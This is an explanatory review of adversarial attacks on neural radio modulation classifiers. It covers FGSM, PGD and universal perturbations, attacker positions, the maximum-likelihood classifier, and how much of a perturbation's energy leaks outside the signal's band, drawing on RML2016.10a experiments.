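# Spectrum-focused adversarial attacks on radio modulation classifiers

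## Modulation classifiers and how they are attacked

Automatic modulation classification (AMC) identifies a radio signal's modulation type from the received samples alone. Neural networks do this well, but researchers have known since 2018 that adding a small, computed disturbance to the signal can make them misclassify it. Most of these disturbances have some of their energy at frequencies the signal does not use, where a filter can remove it and a spectrum display can show it. Spectrum-focused attacks keep the disturbance inside the signal's own band.

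### From bits to samples

A transmitter sends data by varying a carrier, a steady wave at a fixed radio frequency, and the modulation scheme defines how the carrier varies. Each setting of the carrier is a symbol, and the number of symbols sent per second is the symbol rate. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) uses two phases, half a cycle apart, to send one bit per symbol. Quadrature phase-shift keying (QPSK) uses four phases, a quarter of a cycle apart, to send two bits. 16QAM, a form of quadrature amplitude modulation, varies the amplitude as well as the phase, which gives sixteen combinations and four bits. At a given symbol rate, a scheme with more bits per symbol sends data faster, but its symbols are closer together, so noise is more likely to make the receiver mistake one for another.

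The receiver compares the incoming wave with a cosine and a sine at the carrier frequency and stores two numbers at each instant, the in-phase value I and the quadrature value Q. Engineers treat the pair as one complex number, I + jQ, whose magnitude is the signal's amplitude and whose angle is its phase relative to the carrier. Plotted with I and Q as axes, ideal BPSK symbols form two points, QPSK symbols form the corners of a square, and 16QAM symbols usually form a four-by-four grid. In a real recording, noise scatters the points, and a mismatch between the sender's and receiver's oscillators makes the whole pattern spin.

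The sampling rate is the number of I/Q pairs stored per second. It is normally higher than the symbol rate, which is called oversampling. *Channel-Robust Class-Universal Spectrum-Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks on Modulated Classification Models* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated signals with one million symbols and eight million samples per second, or eight samples per symbol, so a recording of 128 samples covers 16 symbols.

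Bandwidth is the width of the frequency range that a signal occupies, and it depends mainly on the symbol rate. Abrupt jumps between symbols would spread energy over a wide range, so transmitters smooth them with a pulse-shaping filter. *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks* (O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy, 2016) uses a common filter with an "excess bandwidth" of 0.35, which means that the signal's bandwidth is 1.35 times its symbol rate. At one million symbols per second, the signal occupies 1.35 MHz of the 8 MHz that eight million complex samples per second can represent. About five sixths of the recorded spectrum then holds little besides noise, and ordinary perturbations leak into this part.

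The discrete Fourier transform shows how a recording's energy divides among frequencies. For $N$ samples $x[n]$ it computes

$$X[k] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n]\, e^{-j2\pi kn/N}, \qquad k = 0, \dots, N-1.$$

Each $X[k]$ is a complex number that gives the strength and phase of one frequency. With 128 samples at 8 MHz, the frequencies are 62.5 kHz apart. The receiver has already removed the carrier, so the signal is centered on frequency zero. Its energy falls in the first few values of $X$, which represent frequencies just above the carrier, and in the last few, which represent frequencies just below it. The inverse transform recovers the samples exactly, so an attacker can write a disturbance as a list of frequency values, leave most of them at zero, and convert the list into a waveform.

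Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the signal's power divided by the noise power, in decibels. At 0 dB the two are equal, at 18 dB the signal is about 63 times as strong as the noise, and at −20 dB the noise is a hundred times as strong as the signal.

### Who classifies modulation, and on what data

Much of the demand for modulation classifiers comes from spectrum sharing. A cognitive radio senses which frequencies are in use and adapts its own transmissions, and knowing what kind of emitter is nearby helps it do so. *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio* (O'Shea and West, 2016) adds regulatory enforcement and diagnostic monitoring to the uses. *Threats of Adversarial Attacks in DNN-Based Modulation Recognition* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues) points to electronic warfare, where the modulation type informs intelligence gathering and the choice of a jamming method. An interceptor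 also has to identify an unknown signal's modulation before demodulating it.

Older classifiers used statistics designed by experts. O'Shea and colleagues instead fed raw samples to a convolutional network, which learns its own filters. At low SNR, it matched the best expert-feature systems with a signal 2.5 to 5 dB weaker. Such a network takes a 2 × 128 table as input, with the I values in one row and the Q values in the other. VT-CNN2, which many later attacks target, has two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. It outputs a confidence value for each modulation type, and the type with the highest value is its prediction.

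Most of the experiments use one dataset, RML2016.10a. It contains eight digital modulations (BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK, 16QAM, 64QAM, PAM4, CPFSK and GFSK) and three analogue ones (wideband FM and two forms of AM). Each modulation has 1,000 examples at each of 20 signal-to-noise ratios, from −20 to 18 dB in steps of 2 dB, for a total of 220,000 examples. Random guessing would be right about 9% of the time, and classifiers do poorly on the noisiest examples even without an attack. Accuracy averaged over the whole dataset therefore combines errors caused by the attack with errors caused by noise.

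RML2016.10a is a simulated dataset, though Zhang and colleagues wrongly call it "actual collected" data. O'Shea and West, who made it, describe generating it in GNU Radio, a free software toolkit for radio processing. They used the first episode of the podcast *Serial* as the source for the analogue signals and the works of Shakespeare for the digital ones, modulated both in software, and passed the result through a simulated channel with clock drift, frequency drift, fading and noise. DeepSig, the company that distributes the dataset, also labels it synthetic.

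It is debatable how much the use of simulated data matters. O'Shea and colleagues defended simulation for an earlier version of the dataset, arguing that radio signals are already artificial, that software generates them just as a real transmitter would, and that engineers understand channel effects fairly well. This defence is more convincing for the signals than for the channels. Boegner, Gulati and colleagues, in *Large Scale Radio Frequency Signal Classification*, judged that existing datasets had too little variety in signal types and channel impairments to show how a classifier would perform in the real world, though their own replacement, with 53 signal classes, is also synthetic. For *MIGOU-MOD*, a recorded counterpart, Utrilla (2020) sent signals built from the same source code and data through a real transmitter, recorded them over the air, and corrected an error in the AM signals.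 DeepSig now offers its old datasets for "historical and educational usage" and advises researchers to make new ones from real data. The attack literature has mostly stayed with RML2016.10a, so its results are at least comparable.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a small signal computed to make a classifier err when an attacker adds it to an input $x$ with true label $y$. The ideal $\delta$ is the smallest one for which the classifier's answer on $x+\delta$ differs from its answer on $x$. Finding it exactly is hard, so attackers approximate it with gradient-based methods like those used in training.

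Training relies on a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the network with weights $\theta$ gives the true label little confidence. The training procedure computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and changes the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the weights alone, computes the gradient with respect to the input, and changes the input so that the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this in one step:

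$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

For a radio recording, the formula moves each of the 256 numbers by $\epsilon$ in the direction where a small change would raise the loss.

The gradient holds good only near the point where the attacker computed it, so one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the form that Madry and colleagues (2017) gave it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the update is

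$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations, and $\Pi$ is a projection that pulls the result back whenever a step has left the set. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses for digital communication signals identification*, write both formulas out for modulated signals, and nothing in them needs to change except the meaning of $x$.

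Both methods compute a new perturbation for every input, which an attacker transmitting over the air may not have time to do. A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a single $v$ that works on most inputs. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2016) showed that such perturbations exist for image classifiers. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the norm of $v$ must stay below a set limit, and $v$ must change the classifier's answer on a random input with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the tolerated failure rate. Once the attacker has $v$, they only have to add it to each input, but the attack is weaker. When Zhang and colleagues attacked their own classifier on RML2016.10a with the same strength limit and ten iterations for each method, PGD reduced accuracy to 20.4% and UAP to 42.6%.

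Two norms are common measures of a perturbation's size. The L∞ norm is the perturbation's largest absolute value, so a limit of $\epsilon$ on it means that no I or Q value changes by more than $\epsilon$. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals* (Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, 2024) constrains its attacks by this norm, as FGSM and PGD usually do. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared values, and its square is the perturbation's energy. It is the more natural choice for a radio engineer because it reflects transmitted power.

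FGSM changes each of the 256 numbers in an example by $\epsilon$, so an L∞ limit of $\epsilon$ gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of $16\epsilon$. If the example is scaled to unit energy, which is how O'Shea and West describe their normalisation, the perturbation has about 2.6% of the signal's energy at $\epsilon = 0.01$ and more than two and a half times the signal's energy at $\epsilon = 0.1$. An L∞ limit therefore means little to a reader who does not know the scale of the data.

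The formulas also assume the white-box case, in which the attacker knows the target network's structure and weights and can therefore compute the gradient. In the black-box case the attacker knows neither, and usually trains a substitute network on the same task and computes the perturbation on that. The perturbation often transfers to the target, but is somewhat less effective there. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler found that it weakens even when the two networks share an architecture and differ only in the random seed used in training.

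### The first attack on a modulation classifier

Lin and colleagues credit Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, with bringing adversarial attacks into wireless communications. The paper is now mainly of historical interest, but it set much of the vocabulary. Sadeghi and Larsson attacked the VT-CNN2 classifier on the RML2016.10a dataset with a refined version of the one-step gradient method. For each wrong label, they searched for the smallest step that caused a misclassification, then used the smallest of these steps. A perturbation about as strong as the background noise made the classifier wrong every time at all three SNRs they plotted.

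They also built a universal perturbation. They collected the gradient directions of a sample of inputs, took the direction these had most in common (the first principal component), and scaled it to the permitted power. They proposed expressing that power as the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), the perturbation's power divided by the signal's, in decibels. At a PSR of −10 dB, where the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power, accuracy fell by half. Random noise of the same power did far less damage. A version computed on a substitute network and shifted in time at random worked nearly as well as the white-box original, so the attacker needed neither the target's weights nor exact timing.

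As Lin and colleagues noted, the main limit of this result is that the attack alters the classifier's input directly, as if the attacker had already broken into the receiver.

### Alice, Bob and Eve

Zhang and colleagues describe the attack using the standard characters of cryptography. Alice transmits to Bob, who cooperates with her, while Eve eavesdrops and runs a modulation classifier as the first step towards reading the message. Alice is the attacker, and she protects her message by adding a perturbation to her own signal to make Eve's classifier fail. She knows every sample before she sends it, so she can align the perturbation perfectly with the signal. Her difficulty is that Bob receives the same altered waveform and still has to decode it.

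In the other common scenario, the attacker is a third party. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler place the classifier inside the legitimate receiver, which uses it to recognise the signals meant for it. A hostile device overhears the transmission, computes a perturbation and transmits it, so that it adds to the original signal at the receiver's antenna. This attacker does not need to keep the message decodable. But the signal it receives differs somewhat from the one that reaches the receiver, and its perturbation may arrive late.

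Attacks also differ in where the perturbation enters. In a receiver-side attack, the attacker adds it directly to the classifier's input; Zhang and colleagues imagine a virus on Eve's machine doing this. In a transmitter-side attack, Alice adds it before transmission, and the radio channel distorts it along with the signal before it reaches Eve. The examples in RML2016.10a already include the effects of a simulated channel, so a perturbation added to them never passes through one, and any attack tested this way is a receiver-side attack. To test transmitter-side attacks, Zhang and colleagues had to simulate their own communication system, in which the perturbation passes through the channel with the signal.

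## How attacking a signal classifier differs from attacking an image classifier

Zhang and colleagues list five features that they say set attacks on radio signals apart from attacks on images. The channel changes, it differs from one receiver to the next, the attacker can reach the target only indirectly, anyone can transmit, and the result is judged with instruments rather than by eye. The contrast is sharpest with digital image attacks, which edit the pixels of a file. But some image attackers alter a physical object that a camera then records, and they face several of the same difficulties.

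### The five features and physical image attacks

A radio signal picks up noise, interference and distortion on its way to the classifier, and the attacker cannot predict these exactly. Zhang and colleagues add that noise also helps the attacker, because a receiver has trouble telling a deliberate perturbation from ordinary interference. An attacker who puts stickers on a traffic sign has a similar problem, since the camera may see the sign from any distance, at any angle and in any light. According to *The Outline of Deception* (2025), physical perturbations usually have to be much larger than digital ones to work under such varied conditions. It describes how Eykholt and colleagues modelled the physically plausible variations, optimised a perturbation over them, and printed the result as black-and-white stickers. A radio attacker can optimise over many possible channels in the same way,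 so the changing channel makes attacks on signal and image classifiers differ only in degree.

Differences between channels are also mostly a matter of degree. A perturbation computed for the path to one receiver works less well on the path to another, much as two cameras in different places see the same sign differently. But the radio attacker can sometimes exploit this. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) point out in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* that a jammer with a directional antenna could aim its energy at the eavesdropper and largely spare the intended receiver, whereas a sticker shows everyone the same pattern.

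Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who sends test signals, watches how the target behaves, and trains a substitute classifier from a limited number of these tests. Studies of traffic-sign classifiers have also tested attacks that rely on indirect access. *DARTS* (2018) computed altered signs on one network and tested them on another, using videos from drive-by tests. The best signs succeeded more than 90% of the time, but both networks were trained on the same data. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports fooling a commercial system in real driving without knowledge of its internals. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) compared several commercial systems and found that some attacks worked every time on a particular function but did not carry over to other vehicle models and sign types.

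An eavesdropper is still harder to attack than a car, because a car can display the speed limit it has read, while a passive eavesdropper transmits nothing for Alice to observe. The probing that Zhang and colleagues describe suits a receiver that visibly adapts to the signals it receives, but not Eve in their own scenario. Alice would instead have to build her substitute from general knowledge of how people train such classifiers.

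Because the radio medium is open, any device within range can add energy to what the receiver's antenna picks up, without touching the transmitter or the receiver. Putting a sticker on a sign to fool an image classifier requires access to the sign, but an attacker could project a pattern onto it from a distance. This difference is therefore also one of degree, though a large one.

Attacks on radio signals differ in kind from attacks on images because they are judged by measurement rather than by human sight. An image attack succeeds if the classifier errs and a person notices nothing wrong, which is why *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* tailored its perturbations to speed-limit signs to make them less perceptible. For a radio signal, engineers measure the bandwidth, the power spectrum and the ratio of perturbation to noise, and Bob can count the bits he decodes wrongly.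 Zhang and colleagues argue that, as a result, the number of altered values, a common norm for images, is less useful in radio than the altered power or the largest change.

### What Flowers, Buehrer and Headley tested

Flowers and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's position. They call the receiver-side attack "direct access" and the transmitter-side attack "self protect". In the "cover" position, a separate device transmits the perturbation, which combines with the signal only at the eavesdropper. One device could protect several small transmitters that lack the power to protect themselves, but its perturbation would have to work at any time shift because the device is not synchronised with them.

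They tested the first two positions with FGSM, assuming full knowledge of the target. The target was a version of VT-CNN2 with longer filters, trained on RML2016.10a. With direct access, a PSR of −10 dB brought its accuracy below random guessing. Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power, or about six times as much, to lower accuracy to the same level.

In Flowers and colleagues' scaling, this perturbation changes each I and Q value by about 0.079. The best-known FGSM image example, a photograph of a panda, used a change of only 0.007. They warn against comparing the two numbers directly, because the tasks differ and the image has at least 196,608 input values, while the radio recording has 256. They suspected that the number of inputs mattered, because a longer recording also lets in more of the attacker's energy. To test this, they trained three copies of the network, one each on recordings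 of 128, 256 and 512 samples. The network with the longest input was the most accurate without an attack, but the order reversed once the PSR rose above −15 dB, and the network with the shortest input did best.

The over-the-air tests added noise and errors in timing and frequency after the perturbation. A BPSK signal with a PSR of −8 dB fooled an eavesdropper with good reception nearly every time, but at a per-symbol SNR of 10 dB the eavesdropper was right 20% of the time. Noise therefore weakened the attack for BPSK and, to a lesser extent, for 8PSK, but not for QPSK.

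A receiver also has to estimate the carrier frequency, and the estimate is never exact. An error of 0.1% of the sampling rate, which is 8 kHz at eight million samples per second, raised accuracy on the attacked signals by about ten percentage points. The classifier had learned to tolerate errors ten times as large on clean signals. FGSM also computes its perturbation for a recording that starts at a particular sample, but an eavesdropper chooses its own starting point. Timing had a larger effect than frequency error; at a PSR of −12 dB, a shift of four samples, or half a symbol, raised accuracy by 20 points. Flowers and colleagues suggest that an eavesdropper could defend itself by classifying several shifted copies of the same signal.

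The attack also caused Bob to make more decoding errors. With BPSK and a −8 dB perturbation, Alice had to transmit with about 2 dB more power to keep his bit error rate (BER), the share of bits he decodes wrongly, the same as without the perturbation. With 16QAM, whose symbols are closer together, a PSR of −4 dB made him misread about 16% of the bits even without noise.

Noise alone does not reliably protect against stronger attacks. *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition* (Maroto, Bovet and Frossard, 2021) attacked a similar network on RML2016.10a with 20-step PGD at a PSR of −20 dB, then added noise of the same power as the perturbation. Accuracy was 32.5% without the noise and 33.1% with it. *SafeAMC* (Maroto, Bovet and Frossard, 2021) repeated the comparison with a larger network on a harder dataset, where the noise raised accuracy from 17.7% to 25.1%. The benefit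 of added noise evidently depends on the attack, the network and the data.

Flowers and colleagues also noted that a radio's front end, the circuits between the antenna and the digital processing, could filter out a high-frequency perturbation because it rejects interference from outside the band. They simulated only noise and the two kinds of offset, so their results don't show how much of an FGSM perturbation would get through such a filter.

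### The best possible classifier

People decide what a photograph shows, and nobody has an exact model of how an object produces the pixels in it. A digital signal comes from a known procedure, in which the transmitter picks each symbol from a fixed set of points and shapes the result with a filter. If the filter and noise statistics are known, a receiver can calculate how probable a recording is under each modulation.

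Suppose that the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in both I and Q, and that the receiver has undone the pulse shaping, which leaves one complex value $r_t$ for each of $T$ symbols. If modulation $M_i$ has $|M_i|$ equally likely points $s_j$, the likelihood of the recording is

$$p(r \mid M_i) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{|M_i|} \sum_{j=1}^{|M_i|} \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2} \exp\left(-\frac{|r_t - s_j|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

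The exponential is large when the received value lies close to a point of the modulation. The sum averages over the points because the receiver does not know which one Alice sent, and the product combines the symbols. The factor $1/|M_i|$ penalises modulations with many points, which would otherwise fit almost anything. *Maximum Likelihood Distillation for Robust Modulation Classification* (Maroto, Bovet and Frossard, 2022) uses this function but prints the constant factors only once, in front of the product, although they apply to every symbol. If all modulations are equally common, choosing the one with the highest likelihood is Bayes-optimal, so no classifier with the same information errs less often.

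Even the optimal classifier makes mistakes. *SafeAMC* claims that an exact likelihood "leads to perfect modulation recognition", but that holds only when the noise is weak enough or the recording long enough. Heavy noise can shift BPSK symbols to positions that fit QPSK better, and the classifier with the fewest errors will then answer QPSK. The 2022 paper argues that such cases are common in the datasets, and that a network trained to give the original label with full confidence learns from misleading examples.

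Maroto and colleagues therefore trained networks on probabilities derived from the likelihood instead of on the labels. With only Gaussian noise, accuracy on clean signals rose from 85.9% to 86.6%, and accuracy under a PGD attack at a PSR of −20 dB rose from 19.5% to 27.3%. When they included channels with fading, in which the signal's strength and phase vary, accuracy under attack rose from 18.9% to 20.0%, which is within the spread they report.

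This weaker result reflects the formula's limits. It requires the noise level and the transmitter's filter, and Maroto and colleagues say that even small errors in these parameters ruin its performance. It also applies only to modulations whose symbols are points in the I/Q plane, which are six of the eleven in RML2016.10a. An eavesdropper who knows little about the channel cannot use it, which is why neural networks took over the task. The formula is useful as a standard for judging those networks.

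Researchers can also use this standard to check whether a perturbation leaves the true class unchanged, as an adversarial perturbation is supposed to. A person can confirm this for an image by looking at it, while for a signal the likelihood can show that the perturbation has turned one modulation into another, in which case the classifier's new answer is correct. Maroto and colleagues suspected this had happened in *SafeAMC*, where they used adversarial training, which means training a network on perturbed examples. Their network stopped telling 16QAM from 64QAM, and they thought that a PSR of −20 dB was enough to change the class between two such dense constellations. They did not confirm this with a likelihood calculation, but if they are right, some of the errors reported in attack papers for these modulations are correct answers.

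Comparing a network with the optimal classifier also shows what the network has learned. If a network worked like the optimal classifier, the most efficient way to make it classify a signal as BPSK would be to move each symbol towards the nearest BPSK point. Maroto and colleagues trained a network on 16 digital modulations with little noise. It reached 100% accuracy on clean signals, but PGD at a PSR of −20 dB reduced this to 4.8%. When they computed perturbations towards BPSK, most symbols moved in other directions. They concluded that the network relied on accidental correlations in the training data. In *SafeAMC*, adversarial training made the symbols move further towards the BPSK points. The evidence for both findings is a few constellation plots, which don't show how general the findings are.

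Ordinary networks learn some of the structure of the task. When Flowers and colleagues attacked a single BPSK signal, the network misclassified it as another modulation with points in the I/Q plane, not as a frequency-shift or analogue type. Under the strongest attacks, it classified a 16QAM signal as 64QAM. *SafeAMC* found similar confusions over a whole test set, where the network tended to mistake BPSK for PAM4 and 16QAM for 64QAM.

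Classifiers that use hand-designed features are no safer. In a test with four modulations, Maroto and colleagues also attacked a classifier based on cumulants, statistics that experts chose for this task. At a PSR of −20 dB, its accuracy fell from 97.7% to 25%, the level of random guessing, while the VT-CNN2 variant kept 48.5%. This test dates from 2021, although Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had reported on adversarial examples against classifiers with traditional features.

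### What high frequency means

In an image, frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across the picture. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. People rely mostly on the low frequencies.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed that networks use fine detail that people barely see. They split test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into low-frequency and high-frequency parts. For some images, the network misclassified the low-frequency part, which looked like the original to a person, but correctly classified the nearly invisible high-frequency part. Using this detail improves accuracy if it really correlates with the content, but it also gives an attacker something to alter without people noticing.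 However, the eight images they show are selected cases. A network trained only on the low-frequency parts reached 75% accuracy on ordinary test images, and one trained only on the high-frequency parts reached 10%, which is chance.

The view that adversarial perturbations are a purely high-frequency phenomenon, which many researchers took from such work, now looks like a generalisation from CIFAR-10. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, confined PGD to chosen frequencies. High-frequency attacks worked best on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, but networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, were sensitive to low and middle frequencies. The researchers concluded that the sensitive frequencies depend on the dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) added the model's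 own frequency bias as a second factor. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, found that convolutional networks were most vulnerable to middle and high frequencies, and transformers to low and middle ones. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports success rates of 79% for low-frequency and 82% for high-frequency attacks on models that process images and text together.

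Filtering only partly repairs an attacked image. Chen and colleagues passed attacked CIFAR-10 images through a low-pass filter and gradually widened it. The accuracy of convolutional networks rose to about 40%, then fell to zero as the filter let more of the perturbation through. They conclude that filtering can effectively reduce a convolutional network's vulnerability, but no filter width restored normal accuracy, and a narrow filter removes much of the picture along with the attack.

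Unlike an image, an oversampled radio signal has frequencies outside its band that carry almost none of the message. A receiver can discard them with little harm to Bob or Eve, which also removes any energy the attacker put there. The symbol rate, pulse shaping and sampling rate determine the edge of the band, so it does not depend on what a classifier has learned. If the receiver sampled only as fast as the signal's bandwidth required, there would be hardly any out-of-band region for a perturbation to leak into.

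The single-sideband AM examples in RML2016.10a are an exception. Maroto and colleagues note that these examples contain only noise, which fills the whole spectrum rather than a band of its own. The network may therefore rely partly on out-of-band energy to recognise this class.

Zhang and colleagues apply an explanation from image research to radio, writing that models easily capture high-frequency components and that unconstrained attacks therefore tend to work through them. This may not hold for radio classifiers. The image research found that the frequencies a classifier is sensitive to vary with the data and the network, so a radio classifier's sensitive frequencies have to be measured on radio signals.

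Out-of-band leakage also has a simpler cause. FGSM and the usual form of PGD keep only the sign of each gradient value, so the perturbation jumps abruptly between $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$, which spreads energy over a wide range of frequencies. When Maiya and colleagues tried to confine attacks to low frequencies, the sign operation pushed some of the energy back into high frequencies. Attacks limited by the L2 norm, which don't use the sign operation, stayed in the low frequencies. Flowers and colleagues saw the same jumps in the Q samples of an attacked BPSK signal, where the perturbation had a conspicuous box shape. Some of the out-of-band energy would therefore appear regardless of which frequencies the classifier relied on.

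## Where a perturbation's energy lies in the spectrum

The sign operation can push energy out of band by itself. Suppose the gradient for the I samples is a 0.5 MHz sine wave, inside the band of a signal with one million symbols per second. At eight million samples per second, each cycle lasts 16 samples, so FGSM produces a perturbation that alternates between eight samples at $+\epsilon$ and eight at $-\epsilon$. This square wave contains odd multiples of its basic frequency. Here, 82% of the energy stays at 0.5 MHz and 18% moves to 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 MHz, all outside the signal's band.

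Each time the perturbation changes sign, it jumps by $2\epsilon$ between neighbouring samples, while the pulse-shaped signal takes about eight samples to move from one symbol to the next. On a plot of the waveform, the jumps look like small kinks in an otherwise smooth curve. These kinks are how out-of-band energy appears in the time domain, since only high frequencies can produce a sudden change.

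Zhang and colleagues plotted how often each perturbation value occurs. Every FGSM value was at the strength limit, and UAP values were either very small or at the limit. Many PGD values fell in between. With their settings, PGD takes ten steps of 0.02 within a limit of 0.1, so a value whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit in five steps, while one whose gradient changes sign can end up short of it. PGD perturbations are therefore less jagged than FGSM's, but each step still moves every value up or down by the same amount. *Spectrum Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Automatic Modulation Classification* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2022), the preprint that preceded the journal paper, had already attributed the high frequencies to such abrupt updates.

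### From one wave to a realistic gradient

A real gradient mixes many frequencies. If its values behave like Gaussian noise, the arcsine law gives the spectrum that remains after the sign operation. The law uses the autocorrelation $R_x(l)$, the average product of two values $l$ samples apart. In the form that *Covariance Recovery for One-Bit Sampled Data With Time-Varying Sampling Thresholds* (2022) gives for sampled sequences, the autocorrelation of the signs is

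$$R_y(l) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{R_x(l)}{R_x(0)}\right).$$

The power spectrum is the Fourier transform of the autocorrelation, so the formula shows how the sign operation moves energy between frequencies. For example, if a gradient sampled at 8 MHz has its energy spread evenly within ±1 MHz, neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.90. The sign operation lowers this correlation to 0.71 and moves about 20% of the energy beyond ±1 MHz. If the gradient's energy were spread evenly over the whole spectrum, the spectrum of its signs would also be flat.

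*A Class of Random Binary Waveforms With Impulse-Like Autocorrelation* (2020) describes the same effect in continuous time, where the signal can switch at any instant. The signal's root-mean-square bandwidth, which weights distant frequencies heavily, becomes infinite no matter how narrow the original noise's bandwidth was. Sampling caps the frequencies, but the energy still spreads.

The 20% figure was calculated by assuming Gaussian gradients, and nobody has shown that the gradients of modulation classifiers are Gaussian. Still, an out-of-band share of about 20% is not evidence that a classifier relies on high frequencies, because a gradient with no out-of-band energy could produce it.

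### Measuring the out-of-band share

Zhang and colleagues measure leakage with the out-of-band energy ratio (OBER), the share of a perturbation's energy that lies outside a chosen band, in decibels. If $s(i)$ are the $N$ frequency values of the perturbation, $f_s$ is the sampling rate and $B$ is what they call the focus bandwidth, their definition amounts to

$$\mathrm{OBER} = 10\log_{10}\left(\frac{\sum_{i=N_s}^{N-N_s}|s(i)|^2}{\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}|s(i)|^2}\right), \qquad N_s = \frac{B\,N}{f_s}.$$

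With 128 samples, an 8 MHz sampling rate and a focus bandwidth of 1 MHz, $N_s$ is 16. The 31 in-band values are the first 16 (numbers 0 to 15), which represent frequencies from zero to 937.5 kHz, and the last 15 (numbers 113 to 127), which represent the matching negative frequencies. The other 97 values are out-of-band. The preprint's version of the measure also counts the two values at exactly ±1 MHz as in-band, which makes little difference.

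White noise has the same average energy at every frequency, so 97/128 of its energy, or 76%, lies out of band, which gives an OBER of −1.2 dB. A lower OBER means the perturbation is better confined to the band, and each 10 dB drop divides the out-of-band share by ten.

Zhang and colleagues report that FGSM, PGD and UAP all had an OBER above −6.64 dB in receiver-side attacks on RML2016.10a, and above −3.57 dB in transmitter-side attacks on their simulated signals. They give only the decibel values, which convert to at least 22% and 44% of the perturbation's energy being out of band. The OBERs are averages over 100 randomly chosen signals.

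The two experiments used different datasets, so their results don't establish that attacking at the transmitter doubles the leakage. RML2016.10a, for instance, includes analogue signals, which the simulated set lacks. In the preprint, however, Zhang and colleagues ran receiver-side attacks on simulated signals with the same symbol rate, sampling rate and channel settings, and FGSM, PGD and UAP put between a quarter and a third of their energy out of band. The dataset alone therefore probably doesn't account for the whole gap, though the target network also changed between the two papers.

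These perturbations are also far from white. At the preprint's upper figure, a third of their energy is out of band, compared with 76% for white noise. On average, an in-band frequency then carries about six times as much energy as an out-of-band one. The 2024 figures are only lower limits, but at those limits the factor would be 11 at the receiver and four at the transmitter. Such a perturbation is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) that attacks such as FGSM spread their energy uniformly over the whole band.

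The receiver-side limit of 22% is close to the 20% that the sign operation would produce from an entirely in-band gradient. The transmitter-side limit of 44% is well above 20%, so the gradient probably had out-of-band energy in those attacks. An average also doesn't show how the energy is distributed. In the preprint, UAP had about the same out-of-band share as the other two attacks, but it produced many narrow spikes beside the signal's band, which would be easier to spot on a spectrum display than the same energy spread thinly.

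### The part that oversampling plays

The sampling rate determines how much of the spectrum lies outside the focus band, where energy can leak. If Eve kept the same focus band and recording length but took four samples per symbol instead of eight, the band would cover 63 of the 128 values, and white noise would have 51% of its energy outside it. At two samples per symbol, the band would cover 127 values, and white noise would have an OBER of −21 dB even though its energy is spread evenly across the spectrum. OBER values are therefore comparable only between systems with the same sampling rate and focus band.

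Eve doesn't know the signal's bandwidth in advance, so she has a reason to oversample and record a wide enough range to be sure of catching it. Bob knows the bandwidth, and his receiver filters out energy outside it. Out-of-band perturbation energy is therefore attractive to Alice because it can reach Eve's classifier while doing Bob little harm.

DelVecchio, Flowers and Headley (2020), in *Effects of Forward Error Correction on Communications Aware Evasion Attacks*, describe an earlier attack in which a neural network learned to fool the eavesdropper, Eve, while keeping Bob's errors low. Without explicit instruction about frequency, the network tended to put its perturbation outside the signal's band. They call this result intuitive, given the assumption that Eve oversamples. The leakage was a good solution to the network's training problem as long as Eve didn't filter, and it had nothing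 to do with sign steps.

DelVecchio and colleagues then trained a network to produce the whole transmitted signal, instead of a perturbation to add to it, and penalised the perturbation's power relative to the signal's. This put more of the perturbation's energy in band, although some remained outside. The new signal also had the same power as the original, whereas the earlier attack had raised the power by 8–10%.

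In *Investigating a Spectral Deception Loss Metric for Training Machine Learning-based Evasion Attacks*, DelVecchio, Arndorfer and Headley (2020) separated the effects of two training goals on the spectrum by training one network only to protect Bob's reception and another only to keep the perturbation weak. The first network's perturbation had a lot of energy in the side lobes, the smaller humps on either side of the signal's main band. The second network's perturbation had a spectrum shaped like the signal's, but weaker.

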